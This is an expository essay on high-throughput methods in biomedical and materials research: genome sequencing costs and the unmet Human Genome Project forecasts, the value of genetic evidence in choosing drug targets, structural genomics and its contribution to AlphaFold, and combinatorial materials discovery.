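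A faulty valuation method is probably the smaller obstacle, because even a company that values a better test correctly may be unable to keep the benefit. It can patent a new molecule, but competitors can pick up much of what it learns from a better disease model. Cancer researchers told Scannell that they know their models are poor. If they paid for better ones, competitors would learn which target they had chosen as soon as they published early trial results, and could make their own drugs against it. Staff also have a reason not to admit that a model is poor, since doing so may get their project cancelled. Academic scientists could do the work, but checking whether a mouse responds to known drugs as patients do is slow and seldom leads to a prominent paper.

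Some companies take validity seriously, and many now look for genetic evidence in people before they start on a target, but this care seems far from universal. Scannell and colleagues cite a review of 28 documents supporting Phase I drug trials, which found that fewer than a third gave any reason for the choice of animal model and none compared it with the alternatives. They propose that companies working on the same disease share the cost of better tests, so that no firm pays alone for something its rivals will also use. Such partnerships already exist, but they have focused more on shared data, research tools and standards than on better tests.

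## Genome sequencing and its medical results

Drug companies can look for genetic evidence about a target because reading DNA has become cheap. The estimated cost of sequencing a human genome fell about 170,000-fold between September 2001 and May 2022, from $95 million to $562. The leaders of the Human Genome Project, the international effort that produced the first human genome sequence, expected it to transform the prevention and treatment of common diseases by 2010 or 2020.

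### How sequencing became parallel

A human genome has about 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA, and the machines of the 1990s could read only a few hundred in a row. Laboratories therefore broke the DNA into pieces, read each piece, and used software to join the readings where they overlapped. Geneticists called this shotgun sequencing, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI).

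To read one piece of DNA, a laboratory copied it many times in a mixture containing a few dyed bases that stop the copying. This produced copies of every possible length, each ending in a base identified by the colour of its dye. The machine drew the copies through a capillary, a hair-thin tube. The shortest copies emerged first, and the machine used a laser to read the colours in order. Each capillary gave one reading of 500 to 600 bases, and a typical machine had 96 capillaries.

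Because the pieces start at random places, a laboratory has to read the genome several times over to avoid gaps. If it reads each base *c* times on average, it misses about e⁻ᶜ of the genome. With six-fold coverage, it misses about 0.25%, or 7 million bases, and needs more than 30 million readings. In a lecture reported by Harvard Magazine (2001), Francis Collins, who led the US part of the project, said that at full speed the project had sequenced a thousand bases every second. Twenty years earlier, he said, sequencing a thousand bases was "about enough to get a Ph.D."

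The machines that replaced capillary sequencers around 2008 read many DNA fragments together instead of in separate tubes. In the most common design, a laboratory fixes hundreds of millions of short fragments to a glass surface and copies each one in place into a small cluster. The machine washes dyed bases over the surface, and each cluster takes up one. A camera photographs the colours, a chemical removes the dyes, and the cycle repeats. After a hundred cycles, the machine has read a hundred bases of every fragment in parallel.

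Short readings are harder to place, so laboratories aim for 30-fold coverage, which takes about 900 million readings of 100 bases. Software usually matches these readings against the reference sequence from the Human Genome Project instead of assembling them from scratch, so cheaper sequencing still relies on the results of that expensive project.

### The cost of a genome

NHGRI estimates that the first human sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion. The United States spent $2.7 billion on the whole project, which also covered maps, other species and new technology. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, give the institute's later estimates:

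| Date | Estimated cost per genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 |
| January 2009 | $232,735 |
| January 2012 | $7,666 |
| October 2015 | $1,245 |
| May 2022 | $562 |

The cost of sequencing a genome fell fastest when laboratories switched to new sequencing machines. It dropped about 930-fold from October 2007 to January 2012, compared with roughly fourfold if it had followed Moore's law.

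These figures include labour, overheads and a share of the cost of the machines. They leave out quality control and the work of finding and interpreting variants (places where one person's DNA differs from another's). For most of the period they are also estimates. Until 2009 the institute's centres mostly sequenced other species, and the institute calculated the cost of a human genome from the cost per million bases.

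Manufacturers quote lower prices. Illumina (2025), the largest of them, gives a price of about $200. Front Line Genomics' *The $100 Genome* (2024, since updated) reports that Element Biosciences introduced a $100 genome in February 2026, after its rival Ultima Genomics had already announced one at $80. Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome in October 2026. Such prices often cover little beyond chemicals, as Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* says of the "$1,000 genome". Customers pay more. Human Longevity (2026) began selling a clinical-grade genome to the public for $599 in August 2026, about ten times Ultima's $60 price.

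Ultima's largest machine can sequence 60,000 genomes a year at 30-fold coverage. That is about 170 million bases a second, compared with a thousand a second for the whole Human Genome Project.

### Forecasts for 2010 and 2020

In *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, Collins (1999) imagined a patient in 2010 named John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol. John gives a cheek swab for 15 genetic tests, and within a week he learns that his risk is 2.5 times the average for coronary artery disease, four times for colon cancer and six times for lung cancer. His doctor prescribes a drug regimen based on his genes that lowers his heart risk to normal. Sobered by the results, John gives up smoking.

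Collins and McKusick (2001) predicted in *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science* that such testing would reach "the medical mainstream in the next decade or so". In a version for general readers, *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins, McKusick and Jegalian forecast that predictive genetic tests were "likely to be available for many common conditions" by 2010. They also forecast that by 2020 gene-based drugs would be "coming on the market for diabetes, hypertension, mental illness" and many other conditions, and every tumor would "undergo precise molecular fingerprinting". The table compares these and their other main forecasts with what happened.

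| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A finished human sequence | 2003 | Met, although about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive, stayed unread until 2022 |
| Genes for some of the most common illnesses | About 2008 | Met |
| Predictive tests for many common conditions | 2010 | Missed in ordinary medicine; companies sold such tests, but they predicted little |
| Genetic tests as standard practice before prescribing many drugs | 2020 | Partly met; routine for a few drugs, such as abacavir for HIV |
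| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, hypertension, mental illness and other conditions | 2020 | Largely missed for the three named; met for a few others, such as high cholesterol |
| Molecular fingerprinting of every tumour, with treatment to match | 2020 | Partly met; common in advanced cancer in rich countries, but most patients had no matching drug |

The forecasts about producing data came true, but those about common diseases mostly did not. Collins had also wanted family doctors to learn genetics and hoped a national coalition would train them, but GEN reports that it closed in 2013 for lack of money.

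In the same 1999 lecture, Collins called untangling the genetics of common diseases "a formidable task". But he and his colleagues expected diabetes to involve only "five to ten" genes, perhaps more. By 2024, geneticists had linked 862 genes to type 2 diabetes (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024, *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*).

### Why common diseases were harder

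Geneticists find most of these genes with genome-wide association studies, in which they measure up to several million variants in many thousands of people and look for those that are more common in people with a disease. With a million independent variants, the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance would produce 50,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore require a result that would occur by chance less than once in 20 million tests, which reduces the expected number of false positives to 0.05.

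The variants that pass usually have small effects. Suppose 10% of people develop a disease, and a variant raises the odds by a tenth, which is typical. A carrier's risk is then about 10.9%, too small an increase to change how a doctor would treat them.

Adding up many variants helps somewhat. In 2018 Amit Khera and colleagues combined millions of them into one score for coronary artery disease and found that 8% of people had at least three times the usual risk. A result like John's is therefore possible, but it takes millions of variants rather than the two genes Collins imagined. Most people's scores are also close to average.

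Most such studies also don't identify the gene responsible. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a study picks out a group of variants, many of which lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes. Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, analysed 100,526 association studies and used software to pick the likeliest gene behind each signal. A variant that alters a protein, the clearest kind of evidence, supported only 13% of the choices. A common alternative is to check whether the same variants also change a nearby gene's activity. Used alone, that check picked the wrong gene 65% of the time. Their software, which combines many kinds of evidence, was wrong about 12% of the time.

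The list of genes has also become too long to be much of a guide by itself. Tsepilov and colleagues linked 78% of all protein-coding genes to at least one human trait. Of the genes linked to a disease, 64% were linked to more than one, sometimes with opposite effects on risk. A variant in the gene *APOE* that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease seems to protect against a common cause of blindness, so a drug that reversed the variant's effect might lower the risk of Alzheimer's but raise the risk of blindness.

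Developing a drug can take decades even after the gene behind a disease is known. In 1989 a team that included Collins found the gene for cystic fibrosis, a lung disease that results from faults in a single protein. This gave drug developers a target, and a high-throughput screen of 228,000 compounds on cells later produced the hit that became ivacaftor, the first drug to correct the protein. Ivacaftor reached patients in 2012 but suited only about 4% of them. A combination that could help about 90% followed in 2019, 30 years after the gene was found.

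### Joyner and Paneth's critique

In *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true* (2019), the physiologist Michael Joyner and the epidemiologist Nigel Paneth concluded that the 1999 lecture's predictions about health had failed. In related journal papers, they argue that the search for disease genes had mostly found variants with small effects, which add little to what a doctor learns from family history, blood pressure and waist size. They also object to the cost. In 2016, they and John Ioannidis estimated that about $15 billion of the $26 billion the US National Institutes of Health gave to outside researchers went to projects matching terms such as "gene", "genome" and "stem cells".

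The spending figure is weak evidence because the word "gene" appears in grants on almost every topic in modern biology. Their case about common diseases is much stronger. Another part of John's story has failed a direct test. Gareth Hollands and colleagues pooled 18 studies in 2016 and found that telling people their genetic risk did not lead them to stop smoking, eat better or exercise more.

Collins conceded part of the point in 2010, when he wrote that the consequences for clinical medicine had "thus far been modest", according to Scientific American.

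### Where sequencing did change medicine

Sequencing has worked best where reading the DNA answers the medical question directly, as in diagnosing rare diseases. A child may have a fault in any of thousands of genes, which doctors used to test a few at a time. A British pilot study published in 2021 sequenced the genomes of people from 2,183 families with undiagnosed and probably genetic conditions, and found the cause in about a quarter of the patients. Roughly a quarter of those diagnoses had an immediate effect on care. The rest ended years of tests and gave information to parents planning another child.

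Prenatal sequencing tests screen for Down syndrome by counting DNA fragments in a pregnant woman's blood. Some of these fragments come from the placenta, which usually has the same chromosomes as the fetus. A fetus with Down syndrome has three copies of chromosome 21 instead of two. If a tenth of the fragments come from the placenta, the extra copy raises chromosome 21's share of all fragments from about 1.3% to 1.365%. In a sample of 10,000 fragments, this raises the expected count from 130 to about 136, a difference smaller than the random variation of about 11. In a sample of 10 million, it raises the expected count from 130,000 to 136,500, while the random variation is only about 360.

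The DNA test became commercially available in 2011. In 2015, Mary Norton and colleagues compared it with standard screening in almost 16,000 pregnancies. The DNA test found all 38 cases of Down syndrome and gave nine false alarms, while standard screening found 30 cases and gave 854 false alarms. Fewer false alarms mean fewer women are offered an invasive follow-up test that carries a small risk of miscarriage. Throughput produced this benefit almost by itself because the machine counts something very close to what the doctor wants to know.

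The results for cancer are more mixed. *Machine Learning SNP Based Prediction for Precision Medicine* lists drugs that doctors now routinely match to a tumour's genes or proteins, including trastuzumab for some breast cancers and imatinib for a form of leukaemia. Cheap sequencing didn't lead to either drug, because scientists developed both before the human sequence was finished, from faults they already knew about. But it does let a hospital check hundreds of genes in one test. John Marquart, Emerson Chen and Vinay Prasad estimated that about 8% of Americans with advanced cancer were eligible for a drug matched to their tumour's genome in 2018, and that about 5% benefited. *Personalization of medical treatments in oncology* says that randomised trials of personalised treatment have shown "little if any evidence of benefits". That overstates the case, given how well imatinib works, but it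 is closer to most patients' experience than the 2020 forecast.

The best-known drugs to come from human genetics block PCSK9, a protein that keeps cholesterol in the blood. In 2003 French researchers traced very high cholesterol in some families to overactive versions of its gene. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues reported that Black Americans who had inherited a broken copy had 28% less LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, and 88% less coronary heart disease than those who had not. The carriers seemed otherwise healthy, which suggested that a drug could block the protein safely. Two such drugs won approval in 2015. In a trial of 27,564 patients, one of them cut LDL cholesterol by 59%. Over about two years it reduced the share of patients who had a heart attack, stroke or other major cardiovascular event from 11.3% to 9.8%.

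Going from the PCSK9 gene to a medicine took 12 years, which is unusually fast. The discovery relied on families and on close study of a single gene, and came before cheap sequencing. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* calls PCSK9 an outlier. The case also shows that a small genetic effect need not mean a weak drug, because a drug can alter the protein far more than a variant does. Tsepilov and colleagues point to a common variant near PCSK9 that changes the odds of coronary disease by only about 7%.

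In 2025 a baby received a gene-editing treatment made for him within months of his diagnosis. KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with a severe deficiency of CPS1, an enzyme the liver needs to clear ammonia, and sequencing identified the faulty letters in his DNA. Doctors in Philadelphia, led by Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru, had a gene editor made to correct one of them. They tested it in cells and animals and gave him the first dose in February 2025, when he was about six months old. He could then eat more protein and needed less medicine to control his ammonia. He is only one patient, and his doctors will have to follow him for years. His case was also easier to treat than most diseases would be, because the doctors knew exactly which letter to change and could reach the liver easily.

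### Do genetically supported drugs succeed more often?

Minikel and colleagues tested the value of genetic evidence across the drug industry. They compared 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease, drawn from a commercial database of projects begun since 2000, with 81,939 links between genes and traits. A pair counted as genetically supported if studies had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one. They then divided the rate at which supported pairs advanced from Phase I to launch by the rate for unsupported pairs.

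Drug projects with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. The advantage was largest in Phases II and III, which test whether a drug works. If 10% of all projects succeed and 7% have genetic support, as in the data, the supported ones succeed about 23% of the time and the others about 9%. That would cut the number of candidates per approved drug from about eleven to four. Larger libraries and faster screens never produced an improvement like this. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, human genetics has higher predictive validity than most laboratory models, because natural genetic variation has already altered the target in people.

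The ratio depended heavily on the strength of the evidence. It was 3.7 for diseases caused by a single gene. *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* reports a ratio of 2.84 where a probably harmful variant changed the protein, but 1.57 where researchers had inferred the gene from its activity. The size of the variant's effect and the year of its discovery made little difference to Minikel and colleagues' result.

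However, geneticists found most of the supporting evidence after the drug projects had begun. The study therefore shows that successful drugs tend to have genetic support, but not that companies starting from genetics will succeed 2.6 times as often. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that older genetic evidence predicted later successes for single-gene diseases. Tsepilov and colleagues get a slightly higher overall ratio of 2.76, but they trained their gene-picking software partly on targets from advanced clinical trials, which may exaggerate the match with approved drugs.

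The ratio also covers only targets that a company had already chosen and taken into trials. A gene picked from an association study is still unlikely to lead to an approved drug. Of the 19 genes that cause inherited forms of diabetes or related syndromes, four are targets of approved drugs for type 2 diabetes. Of the 217 genes that association studies had linked to the disease before 2020, only one more was a target, and of the 645 genes they added later, two were targets.

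Drug companies have so far used little of this genetic evidence. Minikel and colleagues found genetic support for 4.8% of the pairs of drug target and disease in active trials, only slightly more than the 4.2% for pairs that companies had dropped. Genetics helped raise drug approvals after 2010, mainly for rare diseases, but has not yet changed how companies choose most of their targets.

### Failure or delay

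HealthDay (2010) quoted Collins as saying that most of the revolution lay "ahead in the next 10 to 20 years". A forecast can't be proved wrong if its deadline is extended by a decade each time it arrives, so each forecast needs its own fixed date.

That date has passed for John's risk tests, which required only cheap sequencing and a list of variants. Doctors have had both since about 2015. Waiting longer won't make the variants' small effects any larger. Better scores may still help people at the extremes, but it was wrong to forecast that a few genes would reveal which common diseases most people were likely to get.

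The drugs that were forecast could still arrive late. Minikel and colleagues cite an average of 13 years from a genetic discovery to the first trial of a drug based on it, and 21 years to approval. Large association studies began producing results around 2007, so the first drugs from them would be due around 2028, and those based on findings from 2012 around 2033. If few new drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure or mental illness trace back to those studies by then, delay will no longer be a good explanation. Like the drug timelines of McNamee and colleagues, the average covers only successes. And because much of the genetic evidence dates from after 2018, many of the resulting drugs would be approved in the 2040s if the lag stays the same.

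Researchers could run a quicker test by listing the projects that enter trials now, recording which had genetic support beforehand, and comparing Phase II success rates for projects with and without it. They would have the results in the early 2030s. A ratio near 2.6 would mean that sequencing had given the industry a better way to choose targets, and a ratio near one would mean that the retrospective studies had been misleading.

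## Factory-scale protein structure determination

Genome sequencing gave biologists the amino-acid sequences of many thousands of proteins, often without showing what the proteins did. One thing biologists still lacked was the proteins' shapes. A protein is a chain that folds, and its structure is the position of each atom in the folded chain. Folding brings distant parts of the chain together to form the pockets and surfaces through which the protein works, and chemists can design a drug to fit such a pocket. For example, the structure of HIV protease, an enzyme of the AIDS virus, led to the first protease inhibitors (Science, 2008).

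In a 1996 article, the geneticist Eric Lander proposed ten goals to follow the Human Genome Project, including "Identification of all basic protein shapes". *The evolution of structural genomics* (Standley, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2022) traces the field's name to that article. Structural genomics meant solving protein structures on a factory scale, but nobody planned to solve all of them. Proteins in a family share a common ancestor, and their shapes evolve much more slowly than their sequences. Laboratories would therefore solve the structure of one member of each family, and software would use it as a template to model the rest, a technique called homology modelling.

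### From gene to structure

Most structures come from X-ray crystallography, which takes a long series of steps:

1. Biologists copy the gene and insert it into a microbe, usually the bacterium *E. coli*.
2. The microbe makes the protein. Many proteins clump together at this point instead of dissolving.
3. The biologists separate the protein from everything else in the cell.
4. Robots mix it with many different solutions, in the hope that in one of them the molecules will line up as a crystal.
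5. A synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, fires intense X-rays at the crystal, which scatters them into a pattern of spots.
6. Software turns the pattern into a map of the protein's electrons and fits the atoms into it. The spots alone don't contain enough information, so crystallographers also use a related structure or add heavy atoms such as selenium to the protein.
7. The laboratory deposits the model in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive.

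Genome laboratories had one main technology to speed up, whereas structural biologists had to automate all the steps in determining a structure. In the early 1990s Andrzej Joachimiak and six colleagues spent more than two years on the structure of GroEL, a large protein that helps other proteins fold. By 2008 Joachimiak led a centre that solved about 180 structures a year, most of them easier than GroEL's.

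Even an automated pipeline lost most of the proteins that entered it. *Structural genomics of infectious disease drug targets* gives the numbers for one large American centre:

| Stage reached | Proteins | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gene cloned | 4,178 | |
| Protein made in soluble form | 2,376 | 57% |
| Protein purified | 1,483 | 62% |
| Usable crystals | 726 | 49% |
| X-ray structure solved | 226 | 31% |

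Only 5.4% of the cloned genes led to an X-ray structure, although some proteins were still in the pipeline at the time. The same centre did better with some groups of organisms. *Combining Functional and Structural Genomics to Sample the Essential Burkholderia Structome* reports 68 solved proteins from 675 cloned genes, or 10%. Because the losses multiply, raising each of the four percentages in the table by ten points would have more than doubled the number of structures.

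The losses also influenced which proteins the centres solved. If any member of a protein family will do, a centre can replace a protein that won't crystallise with a relative that will, but a biologist who needs a particular human protein can't. Proteins embedded in cell membranes, which include many drug targets, were especially hard to produce and crystallise.

### Three programmes

The largest programme was the US Protein Structure Initiative (PSI), run by the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS). Japan's government funded Protein 3000, and a partnership of charities, public funders and drug companies set up the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC).

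| | PSI | Protein 3000 | SGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2000–2015 | 2002–2006 | From 2003 |
| Main aim | Cover new protein families | Solve at least 3,000 structures | Solve human proteins of medical interest |
| Budget | About $1 billion | The costliest life-science project Japan's government had funded | Shared by public and private funders |
| Structures | About 6,900 to 9,400 | 3,199 | 1,896 by 2021 |

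The PSI began as a ten-year, $600 million plan, according to Norvell in *The Protein Structure Initiative, Five Years Later*. NIGMS's *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel*, completed in December 2007, puts the first two phases at $765 million, including projected spending to 2010. Technology Networks' *NIH Grants Will Advance Studies of the Form and Function of Proteins* puts the third at up to $290 million. The PSI's output is less certain, since Michalska and Joachimiak (2021) write in *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* that it produced more than 9,400 structures, but the PSI centres in their table of the 20 largest programmes total only about 6,900.

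In its first two phases, the PSI mostly chose proteins that differed from anything already in the archive. It counted a structure as unique if less than 30% of its sequence matched that of any solved protein. By that standard, 85% of the 4,800 structures it had delivered by the end of the second phase were unique. Standley and a colleague credited Protein 3000 with covering 1,192 families, compared with 597 for the PSI by the same measure.

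The SGC chose proteins for their medical relevance. *High-throughput production of human proteins for crystallization* describes a list of 1,269 human proteins. The consortium often solved several members of one family, because comparing them can show why a drug binds one protein but not its relatives. The PSI would have considered the second and third members near-duplicates.

Both government programmes later moved towards the SGC's approach. Japan followed Protein 3000 with a programme that picked proteins for their importance in research and industry, and from 2010 the PSI's third phase paired its centres with biologists who had research questions to answer.

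### The dispute over cost and use

Defenders of the PSI said that the cost of a structure had fallen from about $250,000 in 2000 to $66,000 in 2008, *Science* reported. In 2006, Chandonia and Brenner's *The Impact of Structural Genomics* compared the PSI with ordinary laboratories, where a structure cost an estimated $250,000 to $300,000. The PSI's centres averaged $138,000 per structure in the year to January 2005, and the figure at the cheapest centre was $67,000.

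Chandonia and Brenner belonged to a PSI centre themselves, but they acknowledged the weaknesses of this comparison. Nobody had published the method behind the estimate for ordinary laboratories. The PSI's proteins were also smaller, and correcting for size raised its costs from about half the ordinary figure to between 66% and 85% of it. A first-rate traditional laboratory could also match the PSI on cost. Thomas Steitz's group, which worked on the ribosome, the large complex that builds proteins, spent about $166,000 per structure, but each structure contained so many different protein chains that the cost per chain was only $14,000, less than a quarter of the figure at the PSI's cheapest centre.

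The PSI had a clearer advantage in covering new families. The first structure from a family cost it about $1.0 million, compared with an estimated $1.5 million to $5.5 million elsewhere. Structural genomics centres worldwide were producing a fifth of all new structures but about half of the first structures from a family. New shapes were rarer than expected, however. In 2000 Brenner and Michael Levitt forecast that about 40% of the protein domains (self-contained folded units) that such centres solved might belong to a new fold or a new superfamily, a group of distantly related families. The actual share was 16% for the PSI and 4% for ordinary laboratories.

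Other scientists made less use of these structures. Chandonia and Brenner compared 104 structures from structural genomics centres with 104 from other laboratories, all from the same year. About three years later, the centres' structures had a median of 4 citations, and the others had a median of 11.5. A third of the centres' structures had no published paper.

In *An idea whose time has gone*, the structural biologist Gregory Petsko (2007) argued that the whole enterprise was misconceived, because a structure is worth having only as part of an effort to understand what a protein does. Solving one in isolation, he wrote, has "no more intellectual content than does assembling a car". He gave the leukaemia drug Gleevec as an example. Its target can take an open or a closed form, and Gleevec binds the closed one, but the only structure available during the drug's development showed the open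 one. He also argued that homology modelling could not fill in the rest of a family, because the models were inaccurate when two sequences were less than about 50% identical, as they usually were. He calculated that the PSI's $60 million a year would pay for 100 to 200 ordinary research grants.

His remark that drug companies weren't lining up to pay for such structures was only partly fair, since some were already helping to fund the SGC. But the SGC worked on human proteins of medical interest, so the companies' support for it doesn't show that they wanted the PSI's structures.

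Later that year, the official assessment panel praised the pipeline and the new equipment, which ordinary laboratories were adopting too. But it concluded that the large centres were "not cost-effective in terms of benefit to biomedical research". Most of their structures had no link to a known biological function and were little use for designing drugs, which usually requires a structure of the target or a very close relative. The panel also did not think the PSI could ever finish. Sequencing had revealed about 300,000 clusters of similar proteins, of which roughly 10,000 had a known structure. The PSI had supplied about 15% of those, or half a percent of all the clusters, and sequencing kept revealing more clusters.

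Jeremy Berg, the director of NIGMS, replied that most new families had only a few members, so the PSI could cover a large share of proteins by concentrating on big families. He added that even a rough model can show where a disease mutation lies in a protein. Berg also told Science that closing the PSI would do little for individual grants in structural biology, raising their share of the institute's budget from about 6.3% to perhaps 6.7%, because the savings would go back into a general pool.

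Some structures became useful only after a delay. Protein 3000 solved a bacterial protein called VPA0982 without knowing what it did. In 2008 Standley was trying to model a human protein, Zc3h12a, whose loss causes severe immune disease in mice. VPA0982 was only a weak match, but the amino acids the two proteins shared clustered together, as they do at the active site of enzymes that cut RNA. Experiments confirmed that Zc3h12a cuts RNA, and biologists renamed it Regnase-1. Later work found that suppressing it in immune cells can strengthen their attack on tumours. One good case among thousands of structures can't establish value for money, but it shows why counting citations after three years could miss some of the benefit.

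The PSI's own advisory committee, PSIAC (2009), agreed that any third phase should drop the annual targets for the number and cost of structures, and tie its choice of proteins to biomedical questions. NIGMS followed this advice, but in September 2013 it announced that it would wind the PSI down. Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax* reports that NIGMS's new director, Jon Lorsch, partly blamed tight budgets and wanted to give priority to research that scientists proposed themselves. The PSI ended on 30 June 2015. According to NIGMS's *Research Resources* (2016), the institute kept supporting synchrotrons and put new money into cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins without needing a crystal.

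### AlphaFold and the public archive

Five years later AlphaFold, a neural network from Google's AI company DeepMind, predicted many protein structures about as accurately as experiments could determine them. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those with known sequences. Structural genomics had promised a model of almost every protein, and DeepMind had trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank. Standley and colleagues, who include a former member of the archive's Japanese branch, conclude that critics judged Protein 3000 too hastily.

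Structural genomics programmes supplied about 10% of the structures available for training AlphaFold, and the PSI alone supplied 5 to 7%. The American Crystallographic Association reported that the archive reached 100,000 structures in 2014 and was adding about 10,000 a year, so it held roughly 140,000 in the spring of 2018, the cut-off for AlphaFold's training set. Michalska and Joachimiak count just over 14,000 structures from structural genomics worldwide. Ordinary laboratories had deposited the other 90% since 1971, usually to answer a question about one protein. At $100,000 each, roughly the panel's estimate for the PSI, 140,000 structures would cost $14 billion.

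Counting entries understates the programmes' contribution, because ordinary laboratories often solve the same protein many times, with different drugs or mutations. AlphaFold's training gave less weight to proteins with many close relatives in the archive. By 2007 the PSI had supplied about 15% of the clusters with a known structure but only about 6% of all entries. If that ratio held for every programme, together they supplied about a quarter of the distinct structures. That estimate is probably too high, since the SGC often solved close relatives on purpose. The panel also found that other laboratories solved fewer novel proteins as the PSI solved more, so without the PSI they might have filled some of the gaps themselves.

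AlphaFold might have worked without these structures. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues built an open-source copy, OpenFold, and retrained it on much smaller and less varied sets of proteins. It still predicted unfamiliar structures surprisingly well. The programmes probably improved the training data, but there is little evidence that AlphaFold depended on them.

How biologists had organised the data mattered at least as much as who produced it. Every entry records the same kind of information, the positions of the atoms for a given sequence. Two laboratories that crystallise the same protein under the same conditions should get nearly the same structure, so results from different decades and countries can go into one training set. The archive also enforced common file formats and quality checks.

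Crystallographers drew up guidelines for depositing structures in 1989, and journals and funders later made deposition compulsory for most scientists as a condition of publication or support. The PSI also required its centres to release structures promptly, whether or not they wrote a paper. The unpublished structures had almost no value by citation count, but they were as useful as any others for training a neural network.

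Progress was also easy to measure. Since 1994 the CASP contest has given modellers the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, then compared their predictions with the experimental results. Because the structures are unreleased, modellers cannot tune their programs to match them. John Moult, who runs the contest, called the first round "embarrassing". By 2006 about 80% of the models were close enough to the real structure to be informative. The PSI supplied most of the test proteins for several rounds, because its centres could say in advance which structures they would finish during the four months of the contest. AlphaFold's success in 2020 was convincing largely because it came in this contest.

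Cheap sequencing supplied the other data AlphaFold needed. The program compares a protein's sequence with those of its relatives, because two positions that tend to change together have often stayed in contact as the protein evolved. The panel had treated the growing number of new sequences as a reason the PSI could never finish, but for large families those sequences made prediction easier. The panel had also complained that the PSI spent too little on computational methods, and AlphaFold supports that criticism.

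Petsko was wrong to dismiss the goal of a model for every protein, though homology modelling as he knew it would not have reached it. His point about Gleevec has held up better, because AlphaFold usually predicts one form of a protein, which may not be the one a drug binds. AlphaFold also struggles where related sequences give little guidance, as with antibodies, which have very similar overall sequences but bind different molecules. When Standley and colleagues tested a 2022 version on 25 antibodies bound to their targets, it got three right and put 20 entirely in the wrong place. Later versions have improved on this.

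## Combinatorial materials science and the Materials Genome Initiative

Materials scientists began making many samples at once two decades before drug companies did. They look for better alloys, ceramics, plastics and catalysts, and there are far more possible recipes than anyone could try. Advanced Science News' *What ever happened to combinatorial materials discovery* gives 19,600 ways to choose three elements from a list of 50, and about 230,000 ways to choose four. If proportions vary in steps of 10%, each set of three gives 36 mixtures that contain all three elements, so a laboratory making one sample a day would need more than 1,900 years to make the mixtures for every set of three.

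### Many mixtures on one film

Hanak (1970), in *The "multiple-sample concept" in materials research*, proposed making and testing a whole range of mixtures as a single sample. Joseph Hanak was studying superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, at the electronics company RCA. He used sputtering, in which fast-moving ions knock atoms out of a source and the atoms form a thin film on a nearby plate. With sources of two elements at opposite ends of the plate, each end collects mostly the nearer element, and the proportions change smoothly in between. An instrument then scans this composition-spread film, measuring the composition and the property of interest at each point. The method sped up work on two-element mixtures about 30 times and on three-element mixtures about 750 times.

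Sigma-Aldrich's *Combinatorial Materials Science* describes a later version that gives better control of the proportions. A shutter slides across the plate as one element lands on it, which leaves a wedge of that element. The operator turns the plate, adds a wedge of the next element, and repeats the cycle many times. Each wedge is thinner than a single layer of atoms, so the elements mix instead of forming layers.

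In 1995 the physicist Xiao-Dong Xiang, the chemist Peter Schultz and their colleagues at Berkeley Lab in California published *A combinatorial approach to materials discovery*, which replaced the continuous film with a grid of separate samples. They laid a stencil over the plate, deposited one ingredient through the holes, and changed the stencil before adding the next. If each stencil covers half the squares in a different pattern, seven ingredients give 2⁷ = 128 combinations. They then heated the plate to make the ingredients react and tested each square. The experiment showed that the method could identify good materials, but the two families of superconductor it found were already known, so it had not yet shown that the method could find new ones.

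*Tiny Metal Libraries A Big Tool For Materials Scientists*, a Berkeley Lab article by Wooldridge, reports an increase from "about one compound a day to as many as 10,000". At the higher rate, the 1,900 years would shrink to about ten weeks.

### Why a film can mislead

A thin film can have a useful property that a solid block of the same composition lacks, or the reverse. The film is often less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, so many of its atoms lie close to its surface or to the plate it is deposited on. The plate can stretch or squeeze the film's crystal, and atoms can move between the two when the film is hot. Atoms that land on a cool plate may freeze into an arrangement that would not survive melting and slow cooling.

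Mechanical properties are especially hard to judge from a film. A steel's strength depends on grains and particles that form during forging and hours of heat treatment. A crack that would break an aircraft's landing gear can be much longer than a film is thick. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, a test on a film can have high predictive validity for a microchip or a coating, because the product is itself a film, but low validity for a girder.

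Even with films, one laboratory's results can't always be reproduced in another. Joey Luther of the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, who makes semiconductor films, says that other laboratories' published procedures are widely considered hard to replicate (quoted in Squires, 2026, *AI and Robotics Are Speeding Up Discovery*).

### Symyx

Schultz took his idea to Alejandro Zaffaroni, the entrepreneur behind the combinatorial chemistry firm Affymax, and in 1994 they founded Symyx Technologies with $1 million. According to the company history *Symyx Technologies, Inc*, the firm said its methods were 100 times as fast as traditional research and far cheaper per experiment. The German chemical maker Hoechst signed a five-year, $43 million deal with Symyx in 1997, and the firm raised nearly $80 million in a share sale in 1999.

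Testing the samples was harder than making them. Drug companies already had fast assays, but nobody had a quick way to measure the strength of a nanogram of plastic. One chemist told Technology Review in 1998 that making 100,000 compounds at once mattered little "if you have to test them one by one". Symyx had to develop its own screening tools, which it later sold to customers.

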